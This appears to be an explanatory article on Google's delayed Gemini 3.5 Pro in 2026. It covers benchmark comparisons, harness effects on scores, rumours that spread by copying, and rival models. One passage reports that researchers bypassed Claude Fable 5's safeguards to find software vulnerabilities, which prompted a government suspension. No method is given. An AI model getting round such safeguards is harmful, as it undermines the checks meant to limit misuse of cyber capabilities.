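# Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro and the benchmark leaks of June 2026

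## Background: Google's Gemini models and how AI models are compared

Gemini 3.5 Pro is a large AI model that Google promised in May 2026 and had not released when its successor came out in October. On 19 May, Google launched a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and said the Pro version would follow in June. During June, unconfirmed test scores circulated online that placed the unreleased model behind its rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic in coding and reasoning, and late in the month Business Insider reported that the launch had moved to July. On 16 July, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that trouble with coding had contributed to the delay. Google did not release the model in July either. It released three more Flash models between July and September, and on 13 October it made a new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, available to every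 customer. Google's changelog for developers, which lists its releases by date, has no entry for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

### The Gemini line

Gemini is the family of AI models that Google develops at its laboratory, Google DeepMind. The main models take in text, images, audio and video and answer in text or code. Google sells them in several sizes. It builds Flash models for speed and efficiency and Pro models for deeper reasoning and more demanding analysis, as TechCabal's *Gemini 3.5 Flash vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* explains. Flash-Lite, which is smaller still, is for high-volume work where cost matters most. Observers judge Google's place among the leading laboratories mainly by its Pro model, because Google compares that model with other frontier models, the most capable at a given time.

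Software developers who build on these models pay by the token, the unit of text a model reads and writes, which is often a piece of a word. According to Apidog's copy of Google's documentation, 100 tokens is about 60 to 80 English words. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Pro model on sale when the episode began, costs $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, with higher rates for very long prompts. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the software developer Simon Willison compared those prices with the new Flash model's $1.50 and $9, which were three times those of Gemini 3 Flash. The price of a Flash model had therefore risen from a quarter of the Pro price to three quarters in about five months.

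In a Gemini version number, the digit before the decimal point marks the generation, and the digit after it marks an update within that generation. Google's earlier mid-generation updates ended in .5, as in Gemini 1.5 and 2.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to end in .1, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). Google releases Pro and Flash models on separate schedules, so a version may exist in one size but not the other. A Flash model with a higher number is not necessarily better than an older Pro model at every task.

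Gemini 3.5 Pro was meant to join a generation of models that began with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. DeepLearning.AI's article *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* ranked Gemini 3 Pro first in text, web development and vision on Arena, where the public votes on models' answers. The model also led two well-known coding tests for about a week, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed on 17 December and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. Google developed the February model from Gemini 3 Pro, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). A model card is a document in which a developer sets out a model's test results and risks.

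### From checkpoint to general availability

Training starts with pre-training, the largest stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Further training teaches it to reason through problems and follow instructions. During training, the developer saves versions of the model, known as checkpoints, and may try out several before choosing one to release. A leaked score can therefore come from a checkpoint that no customer will ever use.

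General availability means release to all customers. In its list of models, Google uses "stable" for versions that usually do not change and that suit most finished products. A preview is an earlier release that customers can use and normally pay for, but Google may limit how heavily they use it and may withdraw it at two weeks' notice. The notice can be shorter. Google announced on 26 February that it would shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview, and did so eleven days later, on 9 March.

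Gemini 3.1 Pro also came out as a preview. Google said in its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, that general availability would come "soon", but it still listed the model as a preview in mid-October, eight months later. In practice, Google's Pro launches in this period had all been previews, so a June launch of Gemini 3.5 Pro could have meant a preview too.

Almost every account of the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro mentions the context window, which is the most tokens a model can take in at once. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* documentation lists a limit of 1,048,576 tokens, or roughly 630,000 to 840,000 English words, and says an answer can run to 65,536 tokens. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) noted that users can also fill the window with other material, such as video.

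In Google's Deep Think mode, a model does much more computation on a problem before answering. This improves accuracy somewhat but costs much more. DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that on one set of logic puzzles, Deep Think solved 85% at $13.62 per puzzle, while Gemini 3.1 Pro in its ordinary mode solved 77% at $0.96 per puzzle.

### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmarks most relevant here test coding. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It must find and change the right files, and automatic tests then check whether the result works. In Terminal-Bench, the model works at a computer's command line, where it must finish a job such as installing, repairing or configuring software by typing commands and responding to the output.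 Both tests are called "agentic" because the model works through many steps with tools instead of giving a single answer.

An agentic score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it through the task. In Google DeepMind's own table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%, with the same harness for every model. In OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, more than twelve points higher and enough to put it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A leaked Terminal-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret without the name of its harness.

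Reasoning tests are designed to keep models from relying on familiar patterns. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Humanity's Last Exam consists of specialist-level questions across academic subjects. Its results depend on whether the model may search the web and run code. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without those tools and 51.4% with them, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.0% and 53.1%.

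MRCR tests how well a model can use a long context window. In the version Google reports, a long artificial conversation contains eight near-identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the answer to a specific one, such as the third. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% at lengths up to 128,000 tokens but only 26.3% at one million, so the size of a context window is a poor guide to how much of it a model can use reliably.

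GDPval-AA tests models on professional work. Models produce the kind of document or analysis an employer might ask for, and a judge compares the results two at a time. These comparisons give each model an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points below another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of their comparisons. A model 100 points behind should win about 36% of the time, and one 300 points behind about 15%.

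Arena, formerly LMArena, also ranks models by comparing them in pairs, but members of the public judge the answers. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site keeps separate rankings for areas such as text and coding. Because votes are based on preference, a high rank can reflect style or presentation as well as correctness. This makes the rankings less useful for finding out whether code works, but they capture qualities that automatic tests miss, such as whether a web page looks right.

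Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. In February 2026 the index was a weighted average of ten benchmarks and emphasized economically useful work. The firm changes the index's make-up and scale between versions, so scores from February and August may not be comparable.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on that index at release. It scored 57 points, against 53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and led on six of the ten component tests, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. Running the whole index also cost less with Gemini 3.1 Pro ($892) than with Claude Opus 4.6 ($2,486) or GPT-5.2 ($2,304).

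The table gives the scores on the tests described above. The index figures come from *Gemini Takes the Lead* and the others from Google DeepMind's model card.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | 53 | 51 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 52.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 44.4% | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | 84.9% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
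| Terminal-Bench 2.0, common harness | 68.5% | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.2% | not given | 55.6% |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 1317 | 1606 | 1462 |

The model's clearest strength was reasoning. Its ARC-AGI-2 score was more than double the 31.1% of Gemini 3 Pro, released three months earlier. It was weakest on professional work, scoring 289 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on GDPval-AA. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means winning about one in six comparisons.

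Gemini 3.1 Pro's coding results were mixed. It placed only seventh in coding on Arena, and on SWE-Bench Pro it trailed GPT-5.2 slightly and GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 56.8%, by a little more. Yet it was level with the best models on SWE-Bench Verified, an older test of the same type, at 80.6%, and its rating on programming competition problems was almost 500 points above that of GPT-5.2. The model may have been excellent at self-contained problems with a definite answer but less good at the less clearly defined work that programmers hand over in practice. The evidence for that weakness is mainly the Arena ranking, since the gaps on SWE-Bench Pro were small. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro was already showing signs in February of the coding weakness that people complained about in Gemini 3.5 Pro that summer, even though it led the overall index.

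### Why coding mattered to the laboratories

Seventh place in coding was commercially awkward for Google. IT之家's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's June report, says that software development had become the first mainstream business use of the current generation of AI, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had stayed ahead of Google in that market even after Gemini 3 did better than expected. Coding customers are valuable because they pay by the token, and a coding agent uses tokens at every step as it reads through a project, writes changes, runs tests and tries again when they fail.

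Google was already competing for this business. In November 2025 it launched Antigravity, a platform on which AI agents write software, alongside Gemini 3 Pro, as a rival to products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. When it released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview in February 2026, the only area it named for further work before general availability was "ambitious agentic workflows", the long multi-step jobs of which coding is the main example.

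## 19 May 2026: what Google announced, and what others added

Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual conference for software developers. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, spoke at length about Flash and briefly about the larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. In *I/O 2026*, the edited transcript of his remarks, Pichai (2026) said that Google was using Pro internally, that it was "showing great improvements" and that it would come out the next month. He did not name any test or older model as a basis for comparison.

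That transcript does not include the line that later accounts quote most often. *I/O 2026* (2026), Business Insider's news report from the conference, quotes Pichai telling the audience, "Give us until next month to get it to you." Many people had expected the model to come out that day. Pichai gave no reason for the wait, and Google did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment. A day later, Business Insider's *Google Delayed the Gemini 3.5 Pro AI Model* (2026) described first-hand the "audible groans" in the crowd.

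Google made the same promise elsewhere that week. In its launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, the company wrote that it was "hard at work" on the Pro model, that staff were already using it and that it looked forward to "rolling it out next month." Item 7 of Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) repeats this almost word for word. In *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O* (2026), Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, wrote that the model was "currently in testing."

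None of these four texts mentions a context window, price, benchmark score or Deep Think mode for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Pichai's transcript mentions Deep Think once, in a passage about tools for scientists. The conference also had a developer keynote, where technical details might have come up, but Google's recap of it (2026) does not mention 3.5 Pro. Neither does Google's list of highlights for developers, *Building the agentic future* (2026), or its handout for cloud customers (2026).

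Accounts from the time suggest that Pichai did not give a specification aloud, although the edited transcript could have left one out, as it did the stage line. Neither Business Insider article contains a specification. On 20 May WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, drew up a table of everything Google had disclosed about the model. The table, in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Is Coming Next Month* (2026), lists the context window, price, benchmark numbers and model ID as "Not disclosed".

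Google did not promise general availability in June, although many later articles reported that it had. Its words, "coming" and "rolling it out", could also have described another preview. Google also gave no exact date. ofox's *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) forecast a release between 22 and 26 June, partly on the theory that Google tends to release Pro models before a financial quarter ends. FindSkill's *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a guide for ordinary users, reported that by mid-June prediction markets put the chance of a release by the end of the month at roughly 50 to 55%.

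### Business Insider's theory about the wait

The second Business Insider article offered its writer's personal theory that Google was holding the model back to make it better at coding, where Google was probably somewhat behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google had just made Flash the main model in Antigravity, its coding platform. According to the theory, many programmers would soon be using it for real work, and their behaviour would produce data. If an engineer starts a project and abruptly stops the task, for example, something in the model's output may have been wrong. Google could then use these signals to train the Pro model by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Coding suits this method because bad code often fails visibly when someone runs it.

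Pichai had described something similar inside Google. He said the company's own developer tools were processing half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than three trillion by the conference, which had created "a powerful feedback loop helping us improve 3.5". So Google was learning from at least its own staff's coding work. But Pichai did not connect this with the timing of the Pro release, and Business Insider cited nobody at Google who did. A month would also have been a short time to gather customer data, train a large model on it and test the result.

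The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought that Gemini 3.5 Pro "seemingly just isn't ready" and that Google should have waited until it was, then held a smaller event. In *Google Pitches Its AI Coding Tools as the Cost-Effective Option*, Woo reported for The Information that Google came to the conference needing an answer to Anthropic's dominance in coding and tried to change the terms of the competition by stressing a smaller model. Pichai told the audience that the largest corporate users could save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of their work from other frontier models to Flash. That argument did not depend on a Pro model, which may be one reason Google was able to hold the event without one.

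### The two-million-token window

Most June articles about Gemini 3.5 Pro reported a context window of two million tokens, twice that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that number seems to have started as a guess.

Codersera, a company that matches businesses with remote programmers, did much to spread it, though it was sceptical at first. Codersera's *Gemini 3.5 Pro & Flash* (2026), written before the conference, discussed a rumoured test version of the next Gemini and listed the size of the context window among the unconfirmed details that readers should ignore. The day after the conference, WaveSpeed wrote as if the new Pro model would have the same one-million-token window as Flash. On 26 May ofox, which also sells access to AI models, thought that Google would keep that size or increase it, and added that "if anything" it expected two million "as a marketing point". This was speculation, and the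 article noted that Google had published no specifications.

Two days later came Codersera's *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a launch guide for developers. Its summary at the top reads that the model "targets a 2M-token context window", which sounds like a plan of Google's. Further down, the window is only "expected", and confirmed numbers are to come with the model card at launch. Codersera cited no source for either version. It also put a phrase in quotation marks, about "long-context use cases that previously needed Gemini Ultra", and credited it to Pichai, whose published remarks contain nothing of the kind. (Ultra was an earlier name for Google's largest models.)

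*Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Nears June Launch With 2 Million Token Context* (2026), published by the news site Tech Times on 6 June, stated the claim more firmly. Under the heading "What Google Has Promised", it reported that the company had "outlined an ambitious feature set", beginning with the two-million-token window. Those words link to Codersera's guide, and the next lines follow the guide closely. Both say the Pro model absorbs uses that Google "previously routed" to Ultra, and both list those uses in the same order. Tech Times did warn readers that the model's capabilities "remain Google's claims rather than verified performance". The warning was sensible, but it made the mistake worse by casting doubt only on whether Google's claim was true, when Google had not made it.

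After that the number travelled with better and better credentials:

- On 11 June AETHER (2026) gave the window as a target and credited "TechTimes and others".
- In mid-June FindSkill repeated it and displayed the Tech Times and Codersera articles as its sources.
- Also in June, Enterprise DNA's *Gemini 3.5 Pro* put the window in its headline and credited the "Google Blog".
- Around 19 June a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), included the window in an account of "what's confirmed".
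- AI Tools Insight went furthest, citing Google's I/O announcements and adding that an "official Gemini technical report and API documentation" had confirmed the number.

The last of these is very hard to believe. Google's I/O announcements don't include that number, and the product that such documentation would describe had not been released. In July the same context window and Deep Think mode reappeared as a new leak. AInauten's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Leaks with 2 Million Context Window* traced that version to the site Geeky Gadgets, which had taken it from a source called World of AI.

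Google may still have planned a two-million-token window, which was a natural guess for anyone who expected the next model to double the last one's. But the articles should not count as separate confirmations, since several of them lead back to Tech Times and Codersera, and Codersera gave no source. The ofox article suggests that the guess may also be older than Codersera's guide.

### Deep Think

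The Deep Think claim developed in much the same way, though it had a firmer basis because Google already offered the mode with earlier Gemini models. WaveSpeed and AI/ML API's *Gemini 3.5 Pro*, which appeared on 27 May, both left open whether the new model would have an optional mode for longer reasoning. Codersera's guide again gave two answers a day later. Its summary says the model is "targeting" Deep Think, while a list of questions at the end says the mode is "almost certainly" coming. Tech Times then described Deep Think as one of the features that Google had outlined.

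The prediction was reasonable, but Google does not always release Deep Think together with its Pro model. According to the forecaster FutureSearch, subscribers waited about two and a half weeks for Deep Think after Gemini 3 Pro came out, while with Gemini 3.1 the two arrived at almost the same time. So even if Gemini 3.5 Pro had launched on time in June, it might have come without Deep Think.

The articles also got the price of access wrong. Codersera and Tech Times both wrote that subscribers to Google's $250-a-month Ultra plan would get Deep Think with the new model, and FindSkill warned that most of its readers might never use it for that reason. The Decoder's *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026 with three tiers* (2026) reported that Google had cut that plan to $200 at the conference. Google had also introduced a $100 plan, which already included Deep Think according to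 Thurrott's *Google I/O*. The repeated $250 figure suggests that these writers copied from older material or from one another.

### Prices and scores

Google had not announced a price, and guesses differed by a factor of more than seven. The table shows the guesses next to the prices of models already on sale, in dollars per million tokens. The prices of the two rival models come from Codersera's guide.

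| Model | Who gave the figure | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (guess) | WaveSpeed, 20 May | about 2.50 or more | about 15 or more |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (guess) | ofox, 26 May | 2.50–3.50 | 15–20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (guess) | Codersera, 28 May | 2–3 | 12–18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (guess) | Tech Times, 6 June | about 15 | about 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on sale | 2 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | on sale | 5 | 25 |
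| GPT-5.5 | on sale | 5 | 30 |

The three lower guesses are based on the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, with little or no increase. Tech Times instead started from Flash's price and expected the Pro model to cost "roughly ten times" as much, in line with earlier generations. It concluded that this would compare well with Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices.

This reasoning about the price is wrong. Ten times the price of Gemini 3.5 Flash is $15 for input and $90 for output, not $15 and $60. The ratio of ten is also too high, because Gemini 3.1 Pro cost four times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. Four times the price of Gemini 3.5 Flash is $6 and $36, which is already slightly more than GPT-5.5 costs. At $15 and $60, Gemini 3.5 Pro would have cost three times as much as either rival for input and at least twice as much for output.

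Some writers also predicted benchmark scores. Codersera gave "likely" ranges of 60 to 66% on SWE-Bench Pro and 78 to 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The ofox article estimated about 82 to 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by assuming that the Pro model would improve on its predecessor by as much as Flash had. Both labelled their numbers as estimates, but precise-looking scores for Gemini 3.5 Pro were circulating before June, and anyone who copied them without the label could easily have presented them as results.

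### The claim of a preview for cloud customers

Codersera also wrote that selected business customers already had the model in a "limited preview" on Vertex AI, the cloud service through which companies use Google's models. The guide said readers could apply by searching Vertex for "gemini-3.5-pro" and asking to join the list. It also said some people at the conference had received access on stage. Tech Times and FindSkill repeated the claim of a preview, and the DEV Community post described the model as "already live" for these customers.

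This claim is harder to dismiss than the others because Google did work with outside companies. Kurian wrote that Google had "partnered closely with leading organizations" to validate "the Gemini 3.5 series within their own environments". That series could include the Pro model, and companies normally let some customers try a large model before release, so a small private test in May or June is entirely possible.

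But Google announced no such preview, though it did disclose similar tests of other products. In the same post, Kurian wrote that several business customers were already testing CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs security flaws in code. Google also said it was giving its new personal agent, Gemini Spark, to trusted testers. Kurian said of 3.5 Pro only that it was in testing, and Android Central's *Google thinks Gemini 3.5 Flash can finally make AI agents more useful* took this to mean internal testing. Flash is the only specific 3.5 model that Google's posts describe customers using.

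Codersera's own details are also hard to reconcile. Its sample code for calling the model uses the name "gemini-3.5-pro" with a note that the name is still to be confirmed. If customers could already look the model up under that name, there would have been little left to confirm. Neither Business Insider article includes the story about access on stage, though one of the publication's writers was in the room and had good reason to mention it.

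### What two million tokens would have allowed

By Google's rule of thumb, two million tokens is about 1.2 to 1.6 million English words, or more than a dozen novels of ordinary length. Codersera's examples of what would fit were a medium-sized company's software, with about 150,000 lines of code plus tests and documentation, or three months of a small firm's customer support messages. The guide also gave a figure of about 30 minutes of video, but its own rate of 18,000 tokens per minute implies nearly two hours. At that rate, a one-million-token window holds a little under one hour. Some other examples were unrealistic. AI Tools Insight suggested a project of more than 50,000 files, which would leave at most 40 tokens per file.

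With a larger context window, users have to leave out less. When material does not fit, a developer has to cut it into pieces, build a search system that picks the pieces most relevant to each question, and give the model only those. The model can't use anything the search misses. Misses are most likely when the answer depends on a connection between distant parts, such as a definition on page 12 of a contract that changes the meaning of a clause on page 900. If the whole contract fits in the window, the model has both passages and may connect them.

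Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price doubles once a request passes 200,000 tokens, and according to Codersera the higher rate applies to the whole request, not just the excess. On those terms, the input for a full two-million-token prompt would cost $8. Google discounts stored input by 90%, so a developer who asks many questions about the same documents would pay less by storing them.

A larger window would also not have made the model better at finding things in it. Models have to learn retrieval separately in training, and it gets harder as the input grows because more passages resemble the right one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the MRCR test, for example, fell steeply at one million tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored almost the same at that length, 26.6%, according to the table in Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet*. Both models accept a million tokens, but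 they fail this test most of the time when given that many.

A model that overlooks a few passages can still be good enough for someone who wants the main themes of a year of meeting notes. But a lawyer who needs every clause that limits liability would be better off with a model that rejects the file as too long than with one that misses some of the clauses without warning. Codersera advised readers not to take the two-million-token context window as a promise of accurate retrieval. FindSkill quoted a developer who was blunter about the excitement: "Almost nobody is testing whether the model can actually use it." Only Google and any partners it had could run such tests at the time.

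## What could be measured: Gemini 3.5 Flash and the rival models

Google published no test scores for Gemini 3.5 Pro in May or June 2026, so anyone judging its prospects had to work from released models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, from the same generation; Gemini 3.1 Pro, which 3.5 Pro would replace; and the competing models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Flash was easy to test because Google had released it to general availability without the usual preview. Google called it "our strongest agentic and coding model yet". Its price per token was three quarters of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but it used far more tokens. Willison noted that Artificial Analysis had paid $1,552 to run its whole index with Flash, compared with $892 with 3.1 Pro. At those prices, Flash must have used about 2.3 times as many tokens.

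Flash still cost less than half as much to test as GPT-5.5 ($3,357) or Claude Opus 4.7 ($5,117) at their highest reasoning settings, which supports Pichai's argument that companies could save money by switching to it. But GPT-5.5 at its medium setting cost only $1,199. Flash was also fast. According to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, it produced 204 tokens per second, and all but one of the models ranked above it on the index were substantially slower.

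### When the rivals were available

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to ChatGPT subscribers on 23 April and to developers the next day, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). On 28 May, nine days after Google's conference, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 at the same price. Google's launch table for Flash was therefore out of date by the start of June.

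Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5, was stronger still. It launched on 9 June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but it has extra safeguards. Anthropic said that when these detect a request about a risky subject such as cybersecurity or biology, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

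Customers had access to Fable 5 for three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an export-control order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities.

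The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The interruption lasted about nineteen days, though Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put it at two weeks. So for most of the month in which Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro, the strongest rivals customers could use were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

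OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was not out for most of June. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard dates its GPT-5.6 entries to 26 June. Even then, few people could use the model because the US government had asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### The scores

The table compares the six models on the tests that matter most for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Most of the figures come from Google DeepMind's model card for Flash and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The first row comes from *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) by Vals AI, an independent testing firm that ran all six models in Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's default harness. A dash means these sources give no comparable score.

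| Test and version | Who ran it | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus 2 | Vals AI | 74.2% | 70.8% | 68.5% | 71.9% | 80.5% | 76.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus 2 | Google (Flash), Anthropic (Opus 4.8), public leaderboard (others) | 76.2% | 70.3% | 66.1% | 74.6% | 80.5% | 78.2% |
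| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | Each developer | 55.1% | 54.2% | 64.3% | 69.2% | 80.0% | 58.6% |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | Artificial Analysis | 1656 | 1314 | 1753 | 1890 | 1932 | 1769 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize | 72.1% | 77.1% | 75.8% | – | – | 85.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Each developer | 40.2% | 44.4% | 46.9% | 49.8% | – | 41.4% |
| MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | Google | 77.3% | 84.9% | 59.3% | – | – | 94.8% |

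Two of these figures differ from widely cited ones. Google's table lists GPT-5.5 at 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, while OpenAI reported 85.0%. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, but the system card lists Mythos 5 at 80.3% and Fable 5 at 80.0%.

The distinction between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 matters more on Terminal-Bench. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in 20.9% of attempts, which Opus 4.8 then completed. Fable 5 scored 84.3% with this fallback, and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5's score therefore reflects the combination of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which is also what a customer would get.

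### Where Flash beat the older Pro model

Flash scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on every agentic test for which Google gave both scores. The biggest gain was in professional work. Flash's lead of 342 Elo points over 3.1 Pro on GDPval-AA means it should win about 88% of direct comparisons. On Finance Agent v2, Vals AI's test of financial analysis, Flash scored 57.9% and 3.1 Pro 43.0%, with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both at about 52%. Flash also beat all three models on MCP Atlas, which tests whether a model can complete a job by calling a series of outside tools. Google took these results from other organizations' leaderboards, so they are good evidence that Flash had improved at agentic work.

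The improvement on Terminal-Bench is less certain. Google measured a lead of 5.9 points over 3.1 Pro, but Vals AI found only 3.4 points, equal to three of the test's 89 tasks. On the previous version of the test, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) lists both Gemini models at 67.4%.

Flash scored lower than 3.1 Pro on reasoning and long context, by 5.0 points on ARC-AGI-2, 4.2 on Humanity's Last Exam and 7.6 on MRCR at up to 128,000 tokens. It also scored lower on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers, with 23 to 3.1 Pro's 33.

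One plausible explanation is that Google's newer training had made Flash better at using tools and finishing long jobs, while the larger Pro model still knew more and kept track of long inputs better. Google has not disclosed the size of either model, so this is hard to check, but it fits how the press understood the two product lines. Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026) told readers to expect Flash to be weaker than the coming 3.5 Pro at deep reasoning and understanding large amounts of material. If Google could apply the same training to a larger model, 3.5 Pro might have had both sets of strengths.

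### Coding in a large project

That combination might not have solved Google's problem with coding. On SWE-Bench Pro, Flash scored only 0.9 points higher than 3.1 Pro, and it trailed GPT-5.5 by 3.5 points, Opus 4.7 by 9.2 and Opus 4.8 by 14.1.

Terminal-Bench, on which the same model did so well, sets a different kind of task. In one example that Vals AI describes, the model must train a program to classify Yelp reviews. The program has to be smaller than 150 megabytes and reach 62% accuracy on reviews it has not seen. The success criteria are exact, and the model can build everything itself. In SWE-Bench Pro, it must understand code that other people wrote, then make a change that often affects several files without breaking the rest.

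Public votes on Arena showed a similar contrast. On 24 May, Flash ranked first in mathematics on the text leaderboard but 31st in coding. It was tenth in the separate ranking for web development, where Anthropic's models held the top three places.

Tests by other companies also put Anthropic ahead in this kind of coding. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tested models on real programming jobs in its own product. Fable 5 scored 72.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 64.3%. On FrontierCode, a test by the software company Cognition that also measures code quality, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Opus 4.8 13.4% and GPT-5.5 5.7%. Anthropic's account of these two tests includes no Gemini scores, so the results don't show how far behind Google was.

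### How the test set-up changes a score

Scores on the same test can differ by ten points or more because of testing choices that rarely appear in headlines. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a short document about how the company tested Flash, states many of these choices.

The harness often makes the largest difference. Terminal-Bench limits the time for each task, so a capable model can fail if its harness runs commands slowly. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that moving an OpenAI model from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus 2 could lower its score by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they allowed more time per task, which suggests that the model could do the tasks but ran out of time.

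Between two launches, Anthropic switched its Terminal-Bench 2.1 harness from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent, because Terminus 2 ran out of time 2.7 times as often at a high reasoning setting. On 28 May it reported 74.6% for Opus 4.8, as Inven Global noted in *Amidst Codex's Strong Performance... Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.8*. Twelve days later, the Fable 5 system card gave the same model 82.7%. The switch was reasonable, but comparing the new score with Flash's 76.2% would put Opus 4.8 ahead by 6.5 points, when Flash led by 1.6 points in Terminus 2.

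Scores can also differ when the named harness is the same. With Codex, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 according to Anthropic's system card, but 57.3% in Vals AI's tests. Vals AI does not explain the low score. Its Codex runs took less than half as long as its Terminus 2 runs, so a lower reasoning setting may be part of the reason.

Developers also choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Google left Gemini on its default sampling settings and, where it could, used rivals' results at their maximum reasoning settings. This favored the rivals on accuracy but hid the cost of their results. Running the Artificial Analysis index with GPT-5.5 costs nearly three times as much at the highest setting as at medium. More reasoning usually helps on puzzles. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version that OpenAI sells for higher accuracy, scored 83.3%.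 On a timed test, more reasoning can lower the score. When Vals AI ran the older Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 58.4% without extended reasoning and 53.9% with it.

Another difficulty is that developers often test their own models. For SWE-Bench Pro, Google ran its models five times in an internal version of Antigravity and averaged the results, then copied the rivals' scores from their own announcements. The table row therefore compares several models in several harnesses. By 25 May nobody had published an independent test of Flash's score, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy. A gap of one or two points means little under these conditions, but only a very large difference in harness could explain the 25-point gap between Flash and Fable 5.

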